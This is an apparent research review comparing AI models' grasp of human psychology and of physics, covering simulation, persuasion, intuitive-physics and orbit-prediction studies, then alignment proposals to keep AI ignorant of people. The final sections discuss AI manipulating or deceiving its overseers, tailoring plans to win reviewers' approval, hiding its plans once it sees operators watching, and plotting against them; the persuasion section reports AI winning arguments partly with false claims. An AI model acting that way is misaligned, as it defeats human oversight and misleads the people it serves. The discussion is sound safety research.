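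In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 simulated people broadly well across demographic groups, but Bickley points out that it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. He warns that simulated respondents may reproduce the dominant pattern in their training data and understate disagreement. Sohail and colleagues saw something similar in their games, where separate runs of one model played almost alike while people varied a good deal. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated respondents sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable replacements for people.

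These models have nonetheless learned a lot about how Americans respond to messages, and most of that knowledge doesn't come from memorised results. But they have learned about averages, which are easier to predict than individuals. Suppose people's ratings of a policy have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. The average rating of 400 randomly chosen people will typically be within a point or two of the true average, because its standard error is 25/√400, or 1.25. A forecaster who knows the true average can therefore predict the group's average very closely and still be wrong by 20 points about an individual.

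### How one particular person will answer

No forecaster can be expected to predict a person's answers perfectly, because people don't answer consistently. If someone says today that she trusts the courts "a great deal" and says "somewhat" in two weeks, no description of her general opinions would predict both. Researchers therefore compare a model's accuracy with how often people give the same answer when asked again.

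For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and others interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a language model the transcript of each interview and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their first answer about 81% of the time, and the model matched their answers about 69% of the time. The researchers divided the second figure by the first to get a score of 0.85.

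This score somewhat overstates how close the model came to the noise ceiling. Suppose someone says yes with probability 0.9 each time she is asked a yes-or-no question. Two of her answers to the same question will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But a predictor who always says yes will be right 90% of the time, because only her answer is subject to chance, not the prediction. If people instead answer some questions with complete consistency and the rest by tossing a coin, the same 82% agreement implies a ceiling of 82%. For yes-or-no questions, the ceiling is therefore between 82% and 90%. The survey's questions often had more options, but the point still applies. A model with 69% accuracy would reach 84% of the lower ceiling but only 77% of the higher one.

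Most of the model's accuracy came from patterns in what people in general, or people of a certain kind, tend to say. When the model received only basic facts such as age, sex and political views, it scored 0.71, which corresponds to matching about 58% of answers. The two-hour interviews added about 11 percentage points.

The model can't have memorised these participants, since they were private individuals. But some of the questions may have been easy, because someone who complains about taxes for ten minutes has largely revealed how they would answer a question about taxes.

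Tianyi Peng and others (2025) got a more discouraging result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They used people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions to build a simulated version of each person, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones across 19 new studies. The correlation averaged only about 0.2, which means the simulations accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

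These results conflict less than they appear to, because a model can match most people's answers without being able to tell people apart. If 90% of people say they would return a lost wallet, a model that gives this answer for everybody will be right 90% of the time without having learned anything about who would keep the money. Such answers do not raise the correlation. Peng's studies also included questions on new subjects, for which earlier answers would be less helpful.

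Models can pick up some facts about the person they are talking to. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Peters and others in which language models inferred users' personality traits from free conversation better than earlier methods trained for this task. It also cites a study by Cao and others, who predicted how the public sees the personalities of hundreds of famous people using only a model's internal representations of their names. Memory is a good explanation for the second result, because the training text contains a lot about famous people, but it can't explain the first, since the model had to infer the traits from the conversation itself.

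Even so, predicting what one person will do is still much harder than predicting how people behave in general. A model could be as good as a panel of experts at predicting how office workers react to public criticism, but little better than a stranger at predicting how a particular colleague will react.

### Changing people's minds

A system that can predict which message will influence people can also be used to choose it. The *Nature* study tested this with social media posts that might discourage people from getting a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set.

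Live persuasion is harder, because the persuader has to respond to what the other person says. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg and his co-authors tested it on 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three of four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

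The human persuaders included the winners of a tournament that began with 1,154 members of the public. They also included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The top prize was £1,000. Most of the debaters returned for a later experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

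| Human persuaders | Number | Change in rating compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any individual persuader among the public, the tournament winners and the debaters. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

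The volume of argument explains most of this lead. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of fact-checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

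The limits on speed and length changed several things at once, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation. But if it is the main one, the AI didn't need to know which argument would work on a particular person. Someone who hears 37 claims is more likely to hear one that matters to her than someone who hears 12, even if the speaker chose them all without thinking about her. Hackenburg and his co-authors mention this possibility but say their data can't distinguish it from others, such as people taking a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

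The AI was more persuasive than people because it said more, but volume doesn't explain all of its persuasive effect. When limited to human speed, it still matched some of the best debaters in the world, who had trained specifically to beat it. To do so, it had to follow what people said and give relevant answers. That takes some modelling of people, but perhaps not much, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, which earlier experiments had shown to work. Some of the knowledge about what persuades people therefore came from the researchers. They could test whether the AI adapted to individuals by presenting the arguments it chose for one person to someone else with the same initial opinion. If the arguments worked equally well, the AI's model of the individual would have contributed little.

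The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control group, the AI increased average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established, but the ratio of more than three to one is quite uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

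People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. This might mean that it understood them better, or that people who have just given money to charity think well of whoever asked them. The researchers did not limit the AI to human speed in this experiment, so volume could explain its success here as well. They also told it to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Most of the change in attitudes was temporary. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months after the first.

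All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and his co-authors note that the AI's advantage may not extend to friends, doctors and others people already know and trust. A friend also knows things that a person would not mention about herself in a 14-minute chat, and the studies of individual prediction suggest that models mostly lack this kind of knowledge.

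## What current AI systems have learned about physics, and how the two compare

A model that can forecast how people will react to a political message may still fail to notice that a ball has rolled through a brick. AI systems have also progressed unevenly on everyday and scientific physics. Comparing their grasp of physics with their grasp of psychology is difficult partly because researchers mostly test understanding of people with text and intuitive physics with video.

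### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists study intuitive physics in infants by showing them events that break physical rules and timing how long they look. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI models. Its 1,416 computer-generated videos test four rules: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths, and do not pass through one another.

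The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the two possible videos, the ball changes course when it hits a brick and rolls straight on when there is no brick. In the two impossible ones, it rolls straight on despite a brick in its way or suddenly changes course without one. A model therefore can't succeed just by learning that one kind of path looks odd.

| | Original IntPhys test | IntPhys 2 |
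|---|---|---|
| People | Not given | 96.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Researchers asked Gemini, a language model that also accepts video, whether each event was plausible. Meta's V-JEPA models learn by predicting hidden parts of videos, so the researchers measured how much worse the models' predictions became when an event broke a rule.

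The scoring inflates both the human and the model results. The human figure is a majority vote among three people, and if their errors were independent, each person would need to be right only about 88% of the time to produce it. For the models, Bordes and colleagues reported the best of several runs. The gap between humans and models is far too large for either choice to explain.

V-JEPA's fall from 98.3% to 53.8% is harder to interpret. IntPhys 2 has more realistic scenes, uses moving cameras and keeps objects out of view for longer, while the models typically process only 16 to 32 frames at a time. A model that has lost track of the brick can't detect the violation when the ball rolls through it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

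A more recent study supports the idea that models can lose track of a scene even when they have learned the relevant law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video models that learn by predicting pixels, with no extra reward for correct physics. Given two seconds of preceding footage, five of six pretrained models reproduced the laws at all three levels of the test, including an effect that barely appeared in their training data. But applying a law also requires a starting state, such as an object's position and speed. A model that generates a long video in pieces has to carry that state from each piece to the next, so errors in the video may come from errors in the state.

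Small errors also build up when a model has to rely on its own predictions. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, gave small networks two images of a swinging pendulum and had them predict the next 20 seconds of motion. A network that repeatedly predicted the next image's features was typically off by about 50 degrees. Adding a component that learned the pendulum's energy and used it to calculate the motion reduced the error to about 13 degrees. Some of this improvement came from the general form of the equations, which people had supplied.

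### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

A system can also predict accurately without having found the underlying law. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict planets' paths had also learned Newton's law.

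1. They simulated planets orbiting stars and wrote out their positions as 10 million sequences. Each sequence described a different solar system.
2. They trained a network of 109 million weights to predict the next position, much as a language model predicts the next word.
3. They tested it on new solar systems. Its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.
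4. They trained it further to state the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.
5. They repeated this step with about 10,000 simulated solar systems. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's answers.
6. They ran the search on five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong.

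Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. One of the network's formulas was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method. The formula search recovered Newton's law from that method's answers in all five samples.

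The experiment shows that the network's answers about force did not follow any single sensible law, although its predicted paths were almost perfect. The odd formulas don't mean that the network contained a cosine law of gravity, because the search could combine only a few operations, such as addition, multiplication and cosines, and it will return some formula even for inconsistent errors.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying the numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the numbers for the other 440 positions, and mostly did badly. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data, so their difficulty was recognising where it applied. The small Llama model similarly failed to use the information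 it had about Mary and the mouldy crisps.

### Whether the network could have found the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so before training the network had no information that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. Even after training, it had learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out an inverse-square law.

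Liu and colleagues instead represented positions as ordinary numbers. During training, they added random noise to the earlier positions, which taught the network to recover from its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received and checked how well they could read various quantities from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | Match with gravitational force (*R*²) | Match with the shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
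|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. With only two, it had too little of the orbit to do that, so it represented the force, as Newton's theory does. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's speed and direction, which is all Newton's law requires besides the force.

The network that fitted ellipses predicted better, because a curve based on many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only prediction therefore did not favor Newton's account. The researchers steered the network toward that account by restricting its input, and they knew which restriction to choose because they already knew the law. Their task was also easier in that every star had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. And finding a quantity inside a network is weaker evidence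 than showing that the network can use it for a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had tested.

Christou and colleagues kept the tokens but also trained the network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the planetary forecasts, even though the network did not use the extra output to make them.

Sometimes the data fit more than one physical law, so no method could identify the right one from them. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object circling a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. An inverse-square pull of strength 1/*r*² would keep it on that circle, but so would a spring-like pull of strength *r*, since both equal 1 when *r* is 1. Even a perfect, infinitely long recording of this orbit would be consistent with both laws. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2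 would distinguish them, because the inverse-square pull there is 1/4 and the spring-like pull is 2. After 0.4 units of time, the object's predicted positions under the two laws would differ by about 0.14.

Vafa and colleagues' network had better data than this, because its planets followed ellipses, so their distances from the star varied. A spring-like force also produces ellipses, but it puts the star at the centre of the ellipse instead of off to one side. The orbits were therefore enough to rule out a spring-like force, and this kind of ambiguity doesn't explain the network's failure.

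The same ambiguity can arise with people. Suppose a colleague always replies coldly to one man. She may dislike him, or she may dislike criticism and he is the only person who criticises her. More recordings of the two of them would not help us tell which, but seeing how she replies to criticism from someone else would.

### Research problems in physics

The best evidence at the scientific level comes from CritPt, a benchmark that Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 unpublished problems, which cover fields from black holes to biophysics. The paper compares them to warm-up exercises that a supervisor might give a new graduate student. The answers are things like long decimals or complicated formulas, which a model can't easily guess and a program can mark.

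When the benchmark appeared, the best model, GPT-5, solved 5.7% of the problems, and 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. The Decoder reported 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in an early independent evaluation. On 21 October 2026, AnotherWrapper's *CritPt leaderboard* had GPT-5.6 Sol in first place with 32.3%, followed by several models with 31.7%, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, 35.7%.

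On the 70 problems whose solutions are secret, that is a rise from about 4 solved to about 25 in roughly 14 months. The leading models differ by only two or three problems, so their ranking means little. Zhu and colleagues have since released a revised set of problems. Artificial Analysis lets models run code on the new set but not on the old one, so scores on the two are not comparable.

Research physics still seems to lag well behind mathematics. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That is far above the 31.7% in physics, though the conditions of the two tests probably differed. Some of the difficulty may lie in organising the work. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a system that runs a language model as an independent agent, raised the CritPt score of the model Kimi K2.6 from 8% to 21.4%.

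Other benchmarks from 2026 also show limits. On *PRL-Bench*, which imitates longer, more exploratory real research, the best overall score was below 50. *PRBench* gave AI agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to reproduce the numerical results with code written from scratch. *AI is bad at physics*, a blog post about what appears to be the same study, says that no agent fully reproduced any paper's results. The agents could easily answer questions about the papers' methods but kept making small errors in the analysis and simulations.

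Small errors matter more in a long task. If a reproduction takes 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole task correctly only about 8% of the time. An agent could therefore know physics fairly well and still score zero. The study dates from March 2026, and the leading models have since improved on CritPt.

### What AI has contributed to theoretical physics

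AI has also helped physicists with unsolved problems. The best-documented case, from February 2026, concerns gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate the probability of a particle interaction from a quantity called its amplitude, and for decades they had widely assumed that one kind of gluon interaction had an amplitude of zero.

NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula* reports that the physicists had worked out the amplitude by hand for up to six gluons. The results were complicated expressions that they could not simplify, so they evidently already knew that the amplitude was not always zero. They wanted a formula for any number of gluons. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed one and that an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours.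 The group then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. They confirmed that the formula agreed with a standard step-by-step method for calculating amplitudes and satisfied a known constraint on them.

Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. He and one of his co-authors work for OpenAI, but the people who checked the result included physicists at Harvard, Cambridge and the Institute for Advanced Study. The physicists posed the question, worked out particular cases and checked the result, while the models supplied the general formula and the proof, which the group had failed to find. Andrew Strominger of Harvard said his group might have found the answer the next day or never. He had picked the problem because it was hard to solve but easy to state clearly, and many research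 problems are not like that.

Hugging Face mentions two more cases from 2026. Matt Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, has been using Anthropic's Claude Code for particle physics calculations. Joseph Tooby-Smith translated a result about a theory with extra Higgs particles into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and found an error in the original literature.

OpenAI has made a much larger claim, which outside physicists have yet to confirm publicly. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported in October 2026 that the company's models had produced a proof about quantum field theories in four dimensions. OpenAI left publication to a group of outside experts, who had released nothing when the article appeared.

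### People and physics side by side

| Level | People | Physics | Can we compare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prediction | A model matched 69% of individuals' survey answers, which they themselves repeated 81% of the time | The best model scored 57.5% on IntPhys 2, where people scored 96.4% | Only loosely, because the models and media differ |
| Textbook knowledge | No score | No score for physics alone, though agents easily answered questions about papers' methods | No |
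| Research-level work | GPT-4 forecast the results of survey experiments about as well as pooled human judges | The best model solved 35.7% of CritPt, which has no human score | No, because forecasting a result differs from deriving one |
| Control of outcomes | An AI changed opinions by 12.9 points and elite debaters by 8.3 | No result | No |

Only the first row allows even a rough comparison, and there people look easier for AI to understand than physics. Basic facts such as age and politics already helped the survey model, and the interviews closed about half of the remaining gap. On IntPhys 2, the best model got only about a sixth of the way from guessing to human performance.

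A different choice of test would reverse this result. The small Llama model did worse than guessing at predicting what story characters would do, while V-JEPA 2 did slightly better than guessing when tested on objects. The tests in this row also come from different years and involve systems of very different strength.

### Reasons the scores differ besides the subjects

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other people. A novelist may spend a page explaining why a guest won't look at her host, but would rarely mention that the cups stayed on the table. Everyday physics is therefore much rarer in text than everyday psychology, although textbooks and journals cover scientific physics extensively.

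The original IntPhys test provides some evidence that the kind of training matters. V-JEPA, which learned from video, beat Gemini by 42 percentage points on the same subject. But another model that learned by predicting video pixels scored only 59.4%, so training on video was not enough by itself. Some of the gap between V-JEPA and Gemini could come from differences in how they were tested.

Language models may have difficulty with video, whatever it shows. In the experiments that Wu and colleagues collected, the best models matched human judgements less closely on video than on text, though people agreed with one another about equally well on both. If physics tests use video and psychology tests use text, some of the apparent difference between models' grasp of physics and of psychology will be due to the medium.

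Physics problems also suit reinforcement learning because a program can often check the answer, while there is no answer key for how a colleague will respond to an insult. Automatic checking probably helps models more with exercises than with research, since Hugging Face points out that agents in theoretical physics have no reliable signal of whether they are on the right track. People can also provide a training signal through their preferences between answers, and a company could reward a model for every sale it made.

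Raw scores also make people look harder than they are, because human behaviour has a lower noise ceiling than a physics problem with a fixed answer. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. A model that correctly identifies her usual answer 90% of the time will match what she says with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A model that is equally good at yes-or-no questions in physics will score 0.90. To correct for this, researchers could use

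*S* = (accuracy − guessing) / (ceiling − guessing).

This gives (0.74 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.8 for the woman and (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 for physics. The correction needs a good estimate of the ceiling, which few studies of human behaviour report.

### Whether the subject or the data explains the order

Language models seem to have learned about people before physics. GPT-4 could forecast people's average reactions to messages, while the much stronger GPT-5 could solve almost none of the research problems in physics it was given, and other models from the same period as GPT-5 performed close to chance on questions about impossible events. Moravec's paradox can't fully explain this pattern, because children find both people and objects easy to understand, yet language models did far better with people.

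At the everyday level, the training data are the more likely explanation. Text contains a lot of folk psychology and little intuitive physics, and a model trained on video did much better on simple physical scenes. At the research level, we can't tell, because nobody has given models comparable problems in the two sciences.

Some subjects may still be harder to learn than others. Yuan and Liu calculated how many experiments a learner needs if it knows only that the law it is looking for changes smoothly. The number needed to reach a squared error of *ε* grows in proportion to *ε*^(−(*d*+4)/2), where *d* is the number of quantities that describe the situation, plus any that the experimenter controls. For an object moving on a flat surface, *d* is 4 (two numbers for position and two for velocity), and halving *ε* takes 16 times as many experiments. If a person's state took even 20 numbers to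 describe, halving *ε* would take 4,096 times as many.

Those figures describe the worst case. A learner needs far less data if it correctly guesses, as Newton did, that a law has a simple form, and human behavior may have simple regularities too. The formula also assumes that the experimenter can reset the system, which is usually impossible with a person.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train identical networks from scratch, without text or reinforcement learning, on video of a place where both people and objects move, such as a workshop. One network would see nine times as much footage of human behaviour as of moving objects, another would see equal amounts, and a third would see the first network's ratio reversed. Each network would then predict where a dropped tool will land and which tool a worker will reach for, and the researchers would use *S* to correct the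 scores for chance and noise.

If every network learned about objects first, whatever its mixture of footage, the order would be due to differences between the subjects, but if the order changed with the mixture, it would be due to the data. The tests should also include situations that the footage never showed, such as a heavier tool or a worker who wrongly believes that a drawer is empty. Otherwise a network could do well by continuing familiar patterns, as the orbit model did.

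The result would still depend on which predictions the researchers asked for. A worker's next reach may be easier to predict than how a sheet of paper will fall, but the path of a dropped hammer is easier to predict than what the worker will say about it. The researchers would therefore need to choose the predictions before they knew how accurately the networks made them.

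## Whether an AI could know physics but not people

Some alignment researchers have proposed building an AI that would learn a great deal about physical objects and almost nothing about people. It could design machines or medicines, but it wouldn't understand human psychology well enough to deceive the people in charge of it. These proposals assume that developers can separate the two kinds of knowledge and that the resulting system would still be useful.

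### Proposals to keep an AI ignorant of people

In alignment theory, a "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Yudkowsky's version, which could understand material objects and technology extremely well but would model minds only in ways its developers had approved as simple enough to be safe. The limit would apply to human minds, other AIs and, in part, the genie itself. Yudkowsky hoped this would make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers or improve itself. It would also help to prevent "mindcrime", in which an AI simulates a person in such detail that the simulation can suffer.

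To enforce the limit, developers would need to reliably detect when the AI was modelling a person or anything that people partly affect, such as road traffic or the price of steel. Yudkowsky's alternative was a simpler AI that could not modify itself and needed human approval for each new subject, but the people monitoring it could not keep up if it asked for approval every second.

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar idea called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these subjects and inspect its internal workings to check that it modelled nothing else. It might develop nanotechnology or work out how proteins fold. Hubinger expected it to be much less able to trick people. He also thought that a system that models agents, such as humans, could become more like an agent itself,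 so leaving them out might reduce that risk. However, STEM AI could not help with alignment research, which requires thinking about people. Its inventions might therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for more research on AI systems that learn nothing from what people say they want, how they behave or what they approve of. Such a system might still prove theorems or build things with atomic precision. The essay does not propose a particular design.

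### A transit system that looks good

Suppose engineers ask an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. When they test it on invented data, it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting figures and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers should trust these plans more if the AI has never modelled humans. Such an AI can't aim for the engineers' approval, so a plan that looks good is more likely to be good. An AI that has learned what the engineers like may have designed the plan to suit them instead of the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare that AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

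Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, 100 of them good, and reviewers approve 90 of the good ones. If they also approve 5% of the bad plans, two thirds of the approved plans will be good (90 out of 135). If the AI knows the reviewers well enough to get 60% of its bad plans approved, only one in seven will be good (90 out of 630).

Reviewers can create a similar problem even when the AI knows nothing about them. If they reject every plan with a visible flaw and then adjust the AI, they may eventually end up with an AI whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but consider the effect weaker, because it operates only when people revise the system, not throughout the AI's own search for a plan.

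They also worry that an ordinary programming error could reverse an AI's goal. An AI built to solve puzzles would then merely avoid solving them, but one built to satisfy human preferences would use everything it knew about people to frustrate those preferences.

The transit example also illustrates a difficulty that Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. A transit system is for people, so the task is hard even to specify without modelling them. The designer has to know when people travel to work, how far they will walk to a station and how long they will wait.

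### What human oversight teaches an AI

In a conversation with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, published in 2021, Garrabrant gave a new main reason for avoiding human models. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to look inside an AI and tell whether it was thinking about physics or people. He saw no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about people meant to help them or manipulate them. Overseers would not need to make that second distinction if the AI was not supposed to model people at all.

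Shah argued that how much an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task. A physics system needs to know little about them, whoever trains it, while a sales system needs to know a lot. Garrabrant replied that supervision matters too. People reveal little about themselves by checking only whether an answer is right, but if they also judge the reasoning, they show the AI what they find clear, suspicious or acceptable. Shah agreed, and guessed that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, a number he said he had made up, but would make almost no difference for a sales system.

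Developers who want a system ignorant of people would therefore have to give up much of their oversight of how it thinks. The system would have to discover good reasoning through something like evolution, and the result might be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant did not claim to know which danger was greater. He wanted researchers to study both, partly because he was dissatisfied with all the existing plans.

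Shah had also objected to the original essay that an AI could do a vast number of things, and it needs information about people to pick one they would want. If it is choosing among a million transit plans and only one is acceptable, it needs about 20 bits of information, since each bit halves the candidates and 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Engineers can supply some of these bits by stating a budget or a number of passengers. But they may not think to mention that the line must not run through a cemetery, and an AI that knew nothing about people would have no reason to ask.

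Both men thought that an AI confined to science was unlikely to be enough. Shah expected it to be less risky than the alternatives if it was only somewhat more intelligent than humans, but more frightening if it was vastly more intelligent. A system that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the outside world, where it would find people and could quickly learn to deceive them. A commenter on the Arbital page also worried about this kind of safeguard, and thought that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is already deeply wrong with it. The commenter also doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety.

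### Learning about people from slight traces

A capable reasoner might also work out a lot about people from material that barely mentions them, as the humans in *That Alien Message* did about their aliens. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them; engineering problems contain much more. An AI could estimate the size of a human body from staircases and door handles. Locks and encryption would suggest that people want things that belong to others and keep secrets from one another.

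Inferring from locks that people exist and have secrets is far from enough to predict how a woman will answer a man who has insulted her report in front of the office, because many different psychologies are consistent with the existence of locks. But an AI that had made this inference would at least know what to look for if it later got access to more data. A sufficiently general learner could also build a replacement for a component that handled social reasoning, so developers could not solve the problem by removing that component.

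Ordinary text contains a lot of information about how people think. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that some of it is written by people who are thinking about what others think, and some explicitly describes people doing this. Training a system to predict this text therefore rewards it for modelling people who model one another. He feared that such a system would realise sooner that its operators were drawing conclusions from its actions, and would start to hide its plans.

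He thought developers might delay this by never making an AI predict agents of that kind. If they also took other precautions, they might get an AI that was superhuman at engineering but worse than a chimpanzee at anticipating how others would react to its actions. This alone, he warned, would give them an AI that openly plotted to kill them. Its operators would be more likely to notice the plot, but the AI would still want to carry it out.

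### Experiments that remove a subject from the training data

Experiments on current models can test whether developers can keep a fairly general system ignorant of one subject, though not what a superintelligence would infer from a staircase. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology related to biological weapons, training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

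The filtered models did about as well as before on unrelated subjects. On the missing subject, they did no better than chance when the researchers scored each answer separately to keep the models from comparing options. They still lacked most knowledge of it after the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of text about it. This is some evidence that models of this size would not recover a whole subject from a few stray hints.

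However, the filtered models could still use the missing information if it was in the prompt. They did well on questions about biology papers when given a summary that contained the answer. An AI with no knowledge of psychology might likewise make good use of a psychology article it found through a web search, so developers would also have to control what it read after training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried a finer separation, removing medicine but keeping the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, partly because a model can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, had learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

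The largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, it predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to using about one thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model did roughly as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but it was not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. Token filtering worked better on larger models, though all the models tested were tiny compared with the leading systems of 2026.

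Rathi and Radford also trained filtered models to refuse medical questions, and these models learned to do so better than an unfiltered one. A model can therefore recognise a subject it knows very little about. This only partly answers Shah's objection, because a medical question usually contains medical words, whereas a plan for a railway line contains no word that marks it as something people would hate.

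### Why psychology is harder to remove

The success in separating medicine from biology, a closely related field, may only partly carry over to separating physics from psychology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Scientific psychology consists largely of such precise facts, and developers could remove its textbooks and journals, but almost all of folk psychology would remain in the data.

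A list of forbidden terms for folk psychology would have to include words like "wants", "sorry" and "pretended", which would remove most novels, news reports and emails. It would also remove a good deal of physics writing, because textbook exercises are full of people doing things like throwing balls to their friends. A token filter could delete the mentions of people, but the order of the explanations would still reflect what the author expected students to misunderstand.

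Even a very good filter would miss a lot. Suppose that a tenth of a ten-trillion-token dataset reveals something about how people think, which is surely an underestimate, and that the filter catches 99.9% of that tenth. A billion revealing tokens would remain. At Cannell's estimate of 10 tokens a second, a person would need about three years to take in that many. Current models learn less from each token than people do, but a better learner might learn as much.

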